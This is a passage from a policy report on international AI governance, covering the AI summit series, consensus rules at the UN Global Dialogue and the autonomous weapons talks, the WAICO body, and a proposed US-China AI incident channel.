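Velasco and colleagues want to keep some of the host's freedom while making the rest of the series more predictable. They discuss options for each part of the design and cite precedents from other forums.

| Element | Options | Their recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Fixed rotation, as in the G7; bids and a vote; rotation between regions; two hosts together, as in Seoul | Rotate between regions, with countries in each region bidding; decide two years ahead |
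| Secretariat | The host's own staff, perhaps with help from past and future hosts; a small team that stays from one summit to the next; an independent permanent office | The small continuing team, alongside the host's staff |
| Agenda | The host decides; separate workstreams; three successive hosts plan together; a steering committee | A plan covering several years, which three successive hosts and a committee keep up to date |
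| Frequency | Once a year with working groups; about every six months; once a year with a meeting of core members in between | Once a year with the meeting in between |

Under the hosting proposal, only core members could bid. None of the suggested core members is in Africa or Latin America, so a rotation between regions would have no eligible host when it reached either one. The briefing also recommends favouring neutral venues, because the major AI powers must be willing to attend. This is sensible advice, but Switzerland, which would have been ineligible under the plan, fits it better than most of the eligible countries do.

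The series now gives hosts somewhat longer notice but has not adopted the rest of the plan. Switzerland learned 16 months in advance that it would host, and the United Arab Emirates had about two years' notice. The Emirates' role as co-chair in Geneva goes further than the usual troika, because the next host will help run the summit before its own.

Most international organisations began with a treaty, which created an office to organise the meetings. The AI summits started with the meetings and would have to add a secretariat afterwards. The OECD could provide one quickly, as it partly does for the G20 group of large economies, but China is not an OECD member and might not trust it. A permanent independent office would need a budget, a location and a director, and governments can argue about each of those for years. A team of perhaps five people, with staff on loan from the last host and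 the next one, would avoid most of this. Its main job would be to keep a public list of what every government and company has promised and when each promise is due.

The agenda proposal is the least clear. A committee of core members would set the topics on advanced AI, three successive hosts would coordinate, and each host would choose the themes of the open track. But hosts would keep "final authority over their summit's deliverables". If France had followed these rules in 2025, the committee could have put severe risks on the programme, and France could still have declined to negotiate anything about them. No informal body could have forced it to, but a committee would have made the omission visible, and France might have had to explain it.

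The briefing recommends annual summits because meetings every six months wear out small delegations and leave too little time to carry out earlier promises. The gap between summits has grown from about six months between Bletchley and Seoul to nine between Seoul and Paris and twelve between Paris and Delhi. It will be sixteen months between Delhi and Geneva, longer than the briefing recommends. AI companies release several new models in that time, so the meeting between summits that Velasco and colleagues proposed is more important now than when they suggested it. Ministers and technical experts from the core countries would review progress on earlier promises and discuss the latest scientific evidence. Switzerland's preparatory events are a poor substitute because they are meant mainly to start discussion and are open to businesses, researchers and civil society as well as governments.

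A more modest rule might achieve most of the briefing's aims. Each host would reserve one session on the main programme, with ministers present, to discuss promises made at earlier summits, and would control the rest of the agenda. The host would give up an hour or two, and governments could raise unkept promises without its permission. The next declaration could establish the rule in a sentence, without a treaty, if a host were willing to go first.

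### Geneva 2027

The next summit takes place at the Palexpo exhibition centre on 21 and 22 June 2027. Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and BAKOM's two priorities are to use AI for prosperity and to make its use trustworthy, responsible and safe. The communications ministry is preparing the summit with the ministries for foreign affairs and the economy.

The theme of the 2027 Geneva summit has already changed. In February 2026, President Parmelin said in Delhi that the summit would concentrate on international law and building common global rules, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. Six months later, neither of the official priorities mentioned law. Thomas Schneider, a Swiss ambassador, has promised to build on the results of all four earlier summits (Schneider, in *From New Delhi to Geneva*). Because each host chose a different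 subject, that promise leaves the organisers free to choose almost any theme.

The budget is small. Officials began with about five million francs, and the government's estimate in August 2026 was nearly six million, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Sponsors will pay part of it, and by the end of 2025 cantons, companies, foundations and universities had pledged 2.5 million francs. The government says that sponsors must have no influence on the strategy, the official agenda or the political results. That is the right rule, and publishing a list of sponsors and their contributions would make it more credible.

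Switzerland wants ministers responsible for AI to attend instead of heads of government. Rösti has defended this as a way to have "concrete" discussions, according to cash.ch's *Rösti möchte KI-Gipfel als Rahmen für Debatte in der Schweiz* (2026). The internal papers give cost as the main reason. According to them, leaders attract more attention, but the difference would be smaller in Switzerland, which has no powerful president to act as host. The papers also say the choice sets no precedent because Seoul was a ministerial summit. That description of Seoul is only partly true, since leaders met online on the first day.

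The choice could turn out well, because a minister who deals with AI every week can discuss testing standards in a way that a president usually can't, and may stay for both days. But the sherpas will have less leverage, because a government that sends a minister has less prestige at stake if the talks fail. Velasco and colleagues also warn that when some countries send leaders and others send junior officials, the difference can cause friction and suggest unequal commitment. Clearly asking every country to send a minister avoids that, provided the larger powers comply.

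Rösti has said he wants a joint declaration that governments will develop further at the 2028 summit in the United Arab Emirates. He told an industry meeting in September 2026 that he did not want to promise too much and that companies should set most of the standards for trustworthy AI themselves (Blick, *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen*, 2026). Planning one declaration across two summits is new for the series. It could give negotiators time to settle definitions in Geneva and duties a year later, but it could also give every government a reason to leave the difficult parts to the Emirates. Which happens will depend on whether the Geneva text lists the open questions and who must answer them before 2028.

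In early October 2026, members of all six parliamentary groups in the National Council, the lower house of the Swiss parliament, demanded that the 2027 Geneva summit centre on the global risks of AI. According to Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen*, they argued that being a good host is not enough and that the government should provide more resources and explicitly aim for results that others can check. One of them, Isabelle Chappuis, pointed to automated cyberattacks and autonomous weapons.

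Gerhard Andrey, a Green member who helped to lead the effort, wrote in late November that the government had hesitated at first but now recommended that parliament accept the motion. In his column in *Parldigi direkt* (Andrey, 2026), he asks for two results from Geneva. The first is an international basis for handling extreme risks, like those that exist for nuclear energy and for banks whose failure would endanger the whole economy. The second is a set of norms and standards that independent laboratories can test models against. Andrey is a supporter describing his own success. Under Swiss law, a motion binds the government only if both chambers pass it.

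Even a binding motion would commit only Switzerland. It could require the Swiss to put extreme risks on the agenda, pay for more staff and propose a text with measurable duties, but the other governments would still decide what to sign. The practical test will come in early 2027, when the organisers send out a draft. If it includes a measurable duty, governments that dislike the duty will have to ask for its removal, and the sherpas will know which governments asked.

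## Running a consultation body by consensus

A consultation body that works by consensus issues its texts on behalf of every member, so a government can't leave its name off a text, as it can at a summit. It has to accept the text, get it changed or block it. Most of the work therefore goes into finding wording that nobody will block. On some subjects, no such wording exists, or the only wording that every member will accept commits nobody to anything.

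### From draft to adoption

The chair usually writes the first draft, because a text compiled from every member's proposals would be long and contradictory. Members comment, the chair revises, and the cycle repeats. Where members can't agree, the chair puts the disputed words in square brackets. A sentence about testing new AI models might contain both "shall" and "should", each in brackets, which means members haven't yet decided whether testing is a duty. Negotiators give way on one bracketed phrase in return for a concession on another, usually on the understanding that nothing is final until members agree on the whole text.

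A clause can change considerably during negotiations. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations on General Assembly resolution 79/325, which created the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel to inform it. In the second revision of their draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the phrase "non-military domain" only described an earlier agreement, the Global Digital Compact. The third revision added that the resolution itself did not cover military uses of AI. The fourth revision, dated 17 July 2025, extended the limit to everything the Dialogue and the panel would do. The adopted text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), keeps that wording almost unchanged. This was a significant loss for anyone who wanted a broad mandate, since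 neither body may discuss autonomous weapons, for example.

When a text looks ready, the chair can ask whether anyone objects and, if nobody does, declare it adopted. The alternative is the silence procedure, in which the chair circulates the text with a deadline, often 72 hours, and it passes if no member objects in time. The General Assembly worked this way in the spring of 2020, when the pandemic kept delegates from meeting. The procedure suits governments that can accept a text but don't want to speak in favor of it. It is harder on small missions, where one diplomat may cover five subjects and miss the deadline.

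A government can also let a text pass and put its disagreement on record. With a treaty, it can attach a reservation formally stating that it does not accept a particular provision, unless the treaty forbids reservations. With a non-binding text, it can announce that it dissociates itself from a paragraph. A few such statements do little harm. But if all the governments with jurisdiction over the developers of the most advanced AI dissociate themselves from a paragraph about those developers, the paragraph will have little practical effect even though the body has adopted it.

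### The arithmetic of agreement

Suppose each member accepts a text with probability 0.98, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* members accept it is then 0.98ⁿ, which falls quickly as membership grows.

| Body | Members | Chance that all accept |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed core group for the AI summits | 16 | 0.72 |
| Convention that covers autonomous weapons | 128 | 0.08 |
| United Nations | 193 | 0.02 |

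The UN General Assembly adopts more than half of its resolutions without a vote, although these figures imply that it would almost never agree on anything. The model underestimates agreement mainly because states don't decide independently. When the Assembly discussed the scientific panel in February 2026, Uruguay delivered the Group of 77 (2026) statement for a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, and Cyprus spoke for the European Union and 15 other states. If the 193 members behaved like twelve groups, each accepting with probability 0.98, the chance of agreement would be 0.78.

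Countries do not always vote with their bloc, though. Paraguay belongs to the Group of 77 but voted against the panel's members that day. Ukraine joined the statement that Cyprus read out welcoming the panel, but abstained in the vote.

The model also treats the text as fixed, but in practice the chair keeps softening it until the objections stop. If softening raises each state's probability of accepting from 0.98 to 0.999, the chance that all 193 accept goes from 0.02 to 0.82. Softening therefore lets consensus bodies produce many texts, but it also leaves many of them weak.

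Objecting also has drawbacks. A government that blocks a text alone has to explain itself to everyone who wanted the text, and some of them may retaliate on another subject, so many governments with doubts stay silent. Objecting is easier when a second or third country shares the blame, so if the chair can persuade one of three objectors to drop out, the other two may follow.

The chance of reaching consensus depends much more on the few most reluctant members than on the average member's willingness. If 190 states are certain to accept and three others would each independently accept with probability one half, the chance of agreement is one in eight, even though the average probability of acceptance is above 99 percent. A designer should worry more about which members have a strong reason to object than about how many members there are.

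### Ways around an objection

Chairs who expect an objection can issue a co-chairs' summary instead of asking members to agree on a text. The chairs write the summary on their own authority to describe the discussion, so members cannot block any of its sentences but do not have to stand by them either.

Consensus minus one is a rule that lets a body decide over the objection of a single member. The forerunner of the OSCE, a European security organisation, adopted it in 1992 for gross violations of members' commitments and soon used it against Yugoslavia. Chairs elsewhere have also overridden single objections without such a rule. At the UN climate conference in Cancún in 2010, Bolivia objected to the final agreement. Patricia Espinosa, the Mexican foreign minister who presided, declared it adopted anyway, saying that consensus does not give one country a veto. Nearly every other delegation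 supported her, and Bolivia could do little to undermine the agreement from outside. If a chair did the same to the United States or China on advanced AI, the agreement would lack one of the two countries it most needed.

Supporters can also take a blocked text to a body that votes. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that worked by consensus. Within a week, the General Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3. The vote did not bind the three objectors, but it allowed other states to join the treaty.

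### The UN Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue is designed to produce a co-chairs' summary. Under resolution 79/325, it meets once a year for up to two days, alternately in Geneva and New York. The president of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each session, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They choose the main topics and draft the summary. The resolution gives the Dialogue no power to adopt rules. It also provides no new money, so the UN has to staff the Dialogue from existing resources and voluntary contributions.

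The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, co-chaired by Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, 163 countries sent delegations and 3,000 or more people attended, including over 60 ministers and members of at least 1,000 outside organisations. But the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) gives 2,200 participants from over 100 countries, and *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives over 4,200 from more than 170. Some of the counts may include visitors to two other large UN technology meetings held in Geneva that week. If 163 is right, far more governments attended than the 118 or so at the Delhi summit.

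The programme had four themes:

- the opportunities of AI and its social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications
- the divide between countries that can develop and use AI and those that can't
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- human rights

The co-chairs invited governments and outside groups to apply to co-chair the thematic discussions, according to Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*. Governments, companies, campaigners and individuals had already sent in more than 1,500 written submissions.

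The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the four areas of "emerging convergence" that the co-chairs, López and Tammsaar, identified in their summary. The first is that AI holds great promise for development, provided that governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build countries' own capacity as well as their access. The second is that gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills determine which countries benefit, and that closing them will take sustained investment. The third is that human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life. The fourth is that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and that the UN, with its universal membership, is a distinctive place to work on it together.

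None of the four areas mentions capability thresholds or verification. One theme was devoted to safety, but the only safety topic to get its own area was the protection of children, while development accounts for most of the first two areas. The omission is weak evidence about what governments would accept. Two ambassadors looking for common ground after a two-day meeting will naturally leave out divisive subjects, and few delegations had instructions on thresholds or verification, which are technical subjects. Still, those who want thresholds on the UN's agenda have no text from Geneva to cite yet.

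Five months before the co-chairs' summary praised the UN's role, an American representative told the General Assembly that the panel and the Dialogue were a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. If members had had to adopt the summary by consensus, the United States could have insisted on removing the praise. The co-chairs could include it because they needed nobody's agreement, so it does not prove that the United States has changed its position.

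The day after the session, 180 practitioners, officials and campaigners met at the UN's Geneva headquarters to discuss what should follow. The Global Network Initiative, which helped run the discussions, reports in *Governing AI Together* (2026) that participants asked for more openness about who shapes the agenda and what happens to submissions. They wanted more than symbolic participation for the people most affected by AI, especially outside the rich countries. They also called for concrete commitments, including red lines and a principle that AI systems must remain controllable.

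The request for openness is the easiest to meet, and it addresses a weakness of the format. When two co-chairs write the text from 1,500 submissions, outsiders can't tell whether a proposal was left out because it lacked support or because it didn't interest the co-chairs. Publishing a table of the proposals, with the number of governments that backed each one, would largely solve this.

### What the second Dialogue has to agree

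The next session is on 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York. The co-chairs, appointed in October 2026, are Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Their job is harder than López and Tammsaar's because the resolution requires them to consult governments to "agree on common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. The result will go to a review of the Global Digital Compact in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. Governments may also decide in that review whether the Dialogue and the panel continue.

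The resolution doesn't specify how governments are to reach agreement. Consensus is the usual practice, and it would give a veto to a government that has already objected to the Dialogue itself. Williams and Cha could write a short text that repeats the Geneva summary, which most governments would accept. Or they could seek agreement on something specific, such as that developers should test their most capable models before release and tell other governments about serious dangers. That might fail, leaving them with only another summary to send to the review.

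The specific text is the better choice, provided the co-chairs prepare for it to fail. They could publish the last version with the names of the governments that supported it. A proposal with 120 named supporters would be more useful to later negotiators than a general statement from all 193.

### The scientific panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Candidates answer a public call, the Secretary-General recommends 40 of them, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose any conflicts of interest. The first call drew more than 2,600 candidates.

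On 4 February 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres announced his list of proposed experts for the scientific panel on AI. It included two people nominated from the United States, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. Eight days later, the United States asked for a recorded vote on the list. The Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not take part. Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert nominated by Russia, who it said managed a leading state-owned bank.

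The United States objected to the panel as a whole, even though in August 2025 it had let the resolution that created the panel pass without a vote. At the same meeting, it cast the only vote against a text on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Silence under consensus can mean support, indifference or a plan to object later, when there is something more definite to object to. If the appointments had also required consensus, the United States could have left the panel without members.

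Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, leads the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. They presented a preliminary report at the Dialogue on 6 July 2026, less than five months after the panel was appointed. In UN News' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), Bengio said AI was approaching or surpassing human abilities in many fields and outpacing scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt.

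The panel's annual reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and governments do not approve them. The same two features have protected the AI Safety Report from vetoes. The panel has the advantage over that report that 117 governments voted to appoint its members, but the leading AI power voted against. Bengio is in charge of both, which should help keep them consistent, but a government that distrusts him can now dismiss both. After the vote, Britain sensibly asked for the members to publish rules on how they write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements among themselves.

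### Autonomous weapons and the single draft

The talks on autonomous weapons have tested consensus on a much more divisive subject. In 2023 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons instructed a group of government experts to formulate, "by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025). They left open whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group was open to all 128 parties, so any of them could block its report.

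Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked with a rolling text, a single draft that he updated after each round of comments. This stops members from negotiating with rival drafts. Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament talks, lists six full or partial versions between November 2024 and September 2025 in *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. The draft consisted of numbered boxes, each on a different part of the subject. Reaching Critical Will reported that for the March 2026 session, in den Bosch planned to skip the opening speeches, take comments box by box and then have delegations work only on the points that still divided them. With the group's mandate about to expire, he also urged delegations not to introduce new ideas.

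When the March session began, just over 40 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. By the end of the week, over 70 had, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty, counts 66 parties to the convention among them, slightly more than half of the total. On 4 September the group adopted its final report by consensus, as its chair told a United Nations preparatory committee. This method produced agreement on what an instrument might contain, but not on whether it should be binding.

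Supporters of a treaty also used the General Assembly to put pressure on the objectors. Resolutions on autonomous weapons won 152 votes there in 2023 and 166 in 2024. The Assembly then called on the parties, in resolution 80/57, to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". These votes could not change the consensus rule in Geneva, but they let supporters show how isolated the objectors were. However, the objectors included the largest military powers, which could withstand considerable isolation.

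At the review conference in November 2026, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument (Khaama Press), but they did not get consensus. Earlier in the week, Russian objections over procedure had forced the chair to cancel several formal meetings (The News International, *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'*, 2026). On the last night, delegates spent hours on a few words and finished after four in the morning. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told reporters that the result was disappointing but could have been much worse (InfoCom, 2026).

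The wording changed slightly. The 2023 mandate required the experts to formulate elements without prejudging the legal question. The new mandate requires them to develop an instrument and allows them to recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol to the convention. This is a real gain for the supporters, although the same governments can probably block the recommendation in 2028.

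The dispute also disrupted work unrelated to AI. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, was disappointed that procedural disagreements had kept the conference from reviewing how parties carry out the existing convention. The existing protocols cover mines and incendiary weapons, among others, and civilian casualties were rising. When a body needs consensus on its timetable as well as its decisions, a dispute over one item can delay all the others.

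Some observers and former military officers now want states to prepare for talks outside the convention. Groups of willing states have done this before, negotiating separate treaties on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 after consensus talks in the convention fell short. The United States, Russia and China joined neither. They would probably stay out of a separate treaty on autonomous weapons too, but it could still bind many armies and make the weapons harder to defend in public.

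### The test ban treaty of 1996

The clearest case of a text that escaped a veto is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions. Governments negotiated it from 1994 to 1996 in the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body that then had about 60 member states and requires consensus even to forward a text to another body. Scientists from many countries had already spent two decades preparing ways to detect secret tests. In May 1996 the chair, the Dutch ambassador Jaap Ramaker, replaced a draft full of brackets with a clean text of his own, much as in den Bosch did later, and he revised it that summer.

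India objected that the treaty was not tied to a timetable for nuclear disarmament. It also objected to the clause on entry into force, under which the treaty takes effect only after 44 named countries have ratified it. India was one of the 44 and had already announced that it would not sign. In August it blocked both the adoption of the text and its transmission to the General Assembly.

Australia then submitted the same text to the Assembly as its own proposal. On 10 September 1996 the Assembly adopted it by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. India, Bhutan and Libya voted against. The treaty opened for signature two weeks later.

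The vote saved the text from India's veto but left in place the clause that lets any of the 44 countries keep the treaty from taking effect by not ratifying it. Nine of them, including India, had not ratified by 2025. That count includes Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

The treaty has still made a difference. In the 25 years after the vote, only India, Pakistan and North Korea are known to have carried out nuclear explosions, and an international monitoring system has been operating for much of that time. The treaty was not the only reason so few countries tested, because several nuclear powers had already stopped. But the vote gave governments an agreed standard and a treaty to sign, which they would not have had if the text had stayed in Geneva.

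Two features of the case would be hard to repeat with AI. The treaty was finished before anyone thought of moving it to the General Assembly, and all five recognised nuclear powers supported it. There is no finished treaty on autonomous weapons, and two of those five, the United States and Russia, are among the opponents. The Arms Trade Treaty offers a better model for the final clauses, because it needed 50 ratifications from any countries and took effect less than two years after the Assembly's vote.

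### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) may become the first standing, treaty-based body that deals only with AI. Its 29 original signatories include ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. The Russian outlet 360.ru (2026) names all 29, and its list matches those totals, so the founding membership is fairly certain.

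Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam joined the signatories on 31 July 2026, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November there were 38 signatories, and China was the first to ratify, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

Russia accepted the agreement later that month. The Russian business site Klerk.ru (2026) gives 26 November 2026 as the date of both the Russian government's decree and the agreement's entry into force, so it may have confused the two. As of December 2026, it is uncertain whether WAICO legally exists yet.

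WAICO's decision rule is also unconfirmed, but it matters less than usual for the work announced so far. That work includes exchanging technology, coordinating national strategies and running joint research and training, with a focus on developing countries. Few members would want to veto a training programme. The rule would become important if WAICO tried to set safety standards, because China could block a standard under consensus but might lose under majority voting. China will have a great deal of influence under any rule, because it is the host and the depositary, the government that keeps the treaty and records who has joined.

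A government considering membership should first look at three provisions of the agreement: how members adopt decisions, who appoints the head of the secretariat, and who pays. If one country funds most of the budget, equal votes may do little to give members equal influence.

### Rules to settle before the first dispute

The founders of a new body should write its decision rule at the start, when nobody knows who will benefit from it. The parties to the UN climate convention could not agree on when to vote, so the voting rule in their rules of procedure has remained unadopted since the 1990s. They therefore take nearly all their substantive decisions by consensus, and changing this would itself require agreement.

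Consensus is easiest to defend for decisions that impose duties on members. A majority can outvote the United States or China on a limit for advanced AI, but it can't make either of them comply. The case for consensus is much weaker when members are setting the agenda or timetable, or choosing a chair. If a simple majority could have decided procedure in November 2026, Russia could still have blocked a treaty mandate, but it couldn't have cancelled the meetings where others wanted to argue for one.

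Scientific reports should need no approval from governments, and members should vote on appointments to a scientific panel if they can't agree. The founders should state in advance what happens to a draft that fails to reach consensus. The chair could reasonably be required to publish the last version within a month, with the disputed text still in brackets and the names of the governments that asked for them. Governments would then find it a little harder to object, and supporters would have a text to take elsewhere.

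## Setting up a direct channel between rival powers

A direct channel needs only two governments to agree, so it is quicker to set up than a body that works by consensus. It is also easier to break, because either side can end it by not answering. The United States and China have been trying to set one up for AI since 2024. Their companies develop most of the leading systems, and each government has reason to fear that the other will mistake an accident for an attack.

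### Five meetings and two accounts of each

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and officials held them in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese protested against American restrictions on their AI industry, especially export controls on advanced chips. The two delegations issued no joint statement and set no date for another round.

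That November in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting, in nearly the same words. The promise required little of either government, since neither had shown any wish to hand that decision to a machine. But it is still the only commitment about their use of AI that both countries have published.

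The talks resumed under Trump in Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced a dialogue between the two governments, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists and criminals. Elmgren and Koh report in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that he expected discussions to start within four to eight weeks. The first known session took place about four months later.

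| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Concern about misuse of AI, including by China | Protest against American restrictions on Chinese AI |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A protocol on powerful models and non-state actors; "guardrails" | A dialogue on AI between the two governments |
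| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence" dialogue, to meet again by November; an incident channel | An AI dialogue on risks and benefits, to meet again in November; an incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans involved in military decisions; "joint guardrails" | Prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control |

The September accounts, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) and Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), describe much the same arrangement under different names. The two countries' agendas differ more. China's public summary does not list testing advanced models before release, which Bessent included among his aims in a speech on 10 November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

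After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, the two sides' accounts differed even more. The understanding on military AI still has no published text, and Bessent's description of it contains two different rules. One requires human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the other bars AI from acting autonomously in "major military actions". If software picks a route for a supply drone, the first rule would require a person to take part, but the second probably wouldn't. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike. It also notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions no limits on military systems.

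The "guardrails" are even vaguer. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump told reporters he and Xi had agreed on some joint guardrails, and that the White House did not answer a request for details before publication. The phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a weak source that gives no wording for them. Neither government seems to have published any, so a designer should treat them as an intention.

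### Whether the dialogue has met

China and the US have held at least one session of the new dialogue. A spokesman for China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI during their latest round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The spokesman presumably didn't count Geneva because it was not part of the trade talks. Bessent and his counterpart, Vice Premier He Lifeng, led the new session.

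It is unclear whether a second session took place on 27 November, the date 聯合新聞網 gave. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had not announced a date, and on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still gave only the month. As of early December, neither government appeared to have issued an account of a second session.

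Officials might have met quietly or postponed the session by a week, but they do announce other meetings promptly. The commerce ministry announced a two-day meeting of a farm trade working group in Beijing the day after it ended (Global Times' *1st meeting of agricultural working group under China-US Board of Trade*).

### Who leads, and whether trade and chips come too

Diplomats and White House staff ran the Geneva talks. In 2026 the two governments put the officials who already handle tariffs in charge of AI talks. This helps because Scott Bessent and He Lifeng can both take a problem straight to their presidents, they meet often, and their staffs know each other.

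It also ties AI to the trade calendar. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). If the truce collapses and one side cancels the next round, the AI session will probably be cancelled too. Trade negotiators are also the wrong people to judge why a model has escaped from a test environment.

Elmgren and Koh, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, would give an incident channel to different offices. On the American side, the State Department would lead, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government office that tests models with the leading developers. In China, the foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI and reviews models before release. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian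 agencies because political disputes tend to disrupt military contacts more. Bessent and He could still keep the political talks and leave the incident line to people who can answer it every day.

They also expect Americans to worry that China will demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier channels. They answer that neither side can use participation as leverage if both are about equally afraid of the dangers the channel is meant to address. They see some signs of this. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, seems to have pushed the Trump administration towards closer oversight, and China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. This is reasonable evidence that both governments are concerned, but their concern is harder to rely on when the same negotiators are also bargaining over the soybean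 trade.

Chips are the hardest issue for a direct channel between the US and China. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). On 1 December China's commerce ministry called the rules an attempt to hold back Chinese AI (HK01, 2026). The governments have not published terms that settle whether the AI dialogue covers export controls.

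Excluding chips and tariffs would keep the talks on risk, but it would remove what China most visibly wants from Washington. Whether that matters depends on what the forum is seeking. A limit on training or deployment is hard to accept, so negotiators may need to offer concessions on chips or tariffs in return. A warning about a runaway system takes little effort to send and helps the receiver at once. The forum should therefore let delegations link AI limits to other subjects in the political talks, but use the incident line only for incidents.

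A channel that officials use only in emergencies will probably fail when one occurs. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for "a habit of talking". Operators of the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow sent each other test messages every hour. An AI line could manage with a daily test, a monthly call between technical staff and a political session twice a year. The monthly call matters most, because technical staff would learn which of their counterparts they can believe.

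### From incident to alert

The United States and China already have hotlines, but they are badly suited to AI. According to Elmgren and Koh, a call on the line between the defence ministries needs 48 hours' notice, and nobody on any of the lines has the expertise to explain what a model is doing. The record in political crises is worse. China did not answer calls on the leaders' hotline after American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001.

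A new line would work in four steps.

1. An event meets the trigger. Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as a discrete event in which a system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. They leave out gradual problems, such as a model whose performance slowly declines, and hostile acts that one side attributes to the other state.
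2. The developer tells its own government, and a named office decides whether to send an alert. Both countries' domestic reporting is still weak. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, for example, gives developers 15 days to report most of the incidents it covers, which is far too slow for this purpose.
3. The office sends a standard form. It should say what the system did, when it started, which networks it has reached, whether it is still running and whom to call. It should not explain how the system got in, because that would help the next attacker.
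4. The receiver acknowledges the message, searches its own networks and reports back. It should also agree to ask questions before it publicly blames the sender.

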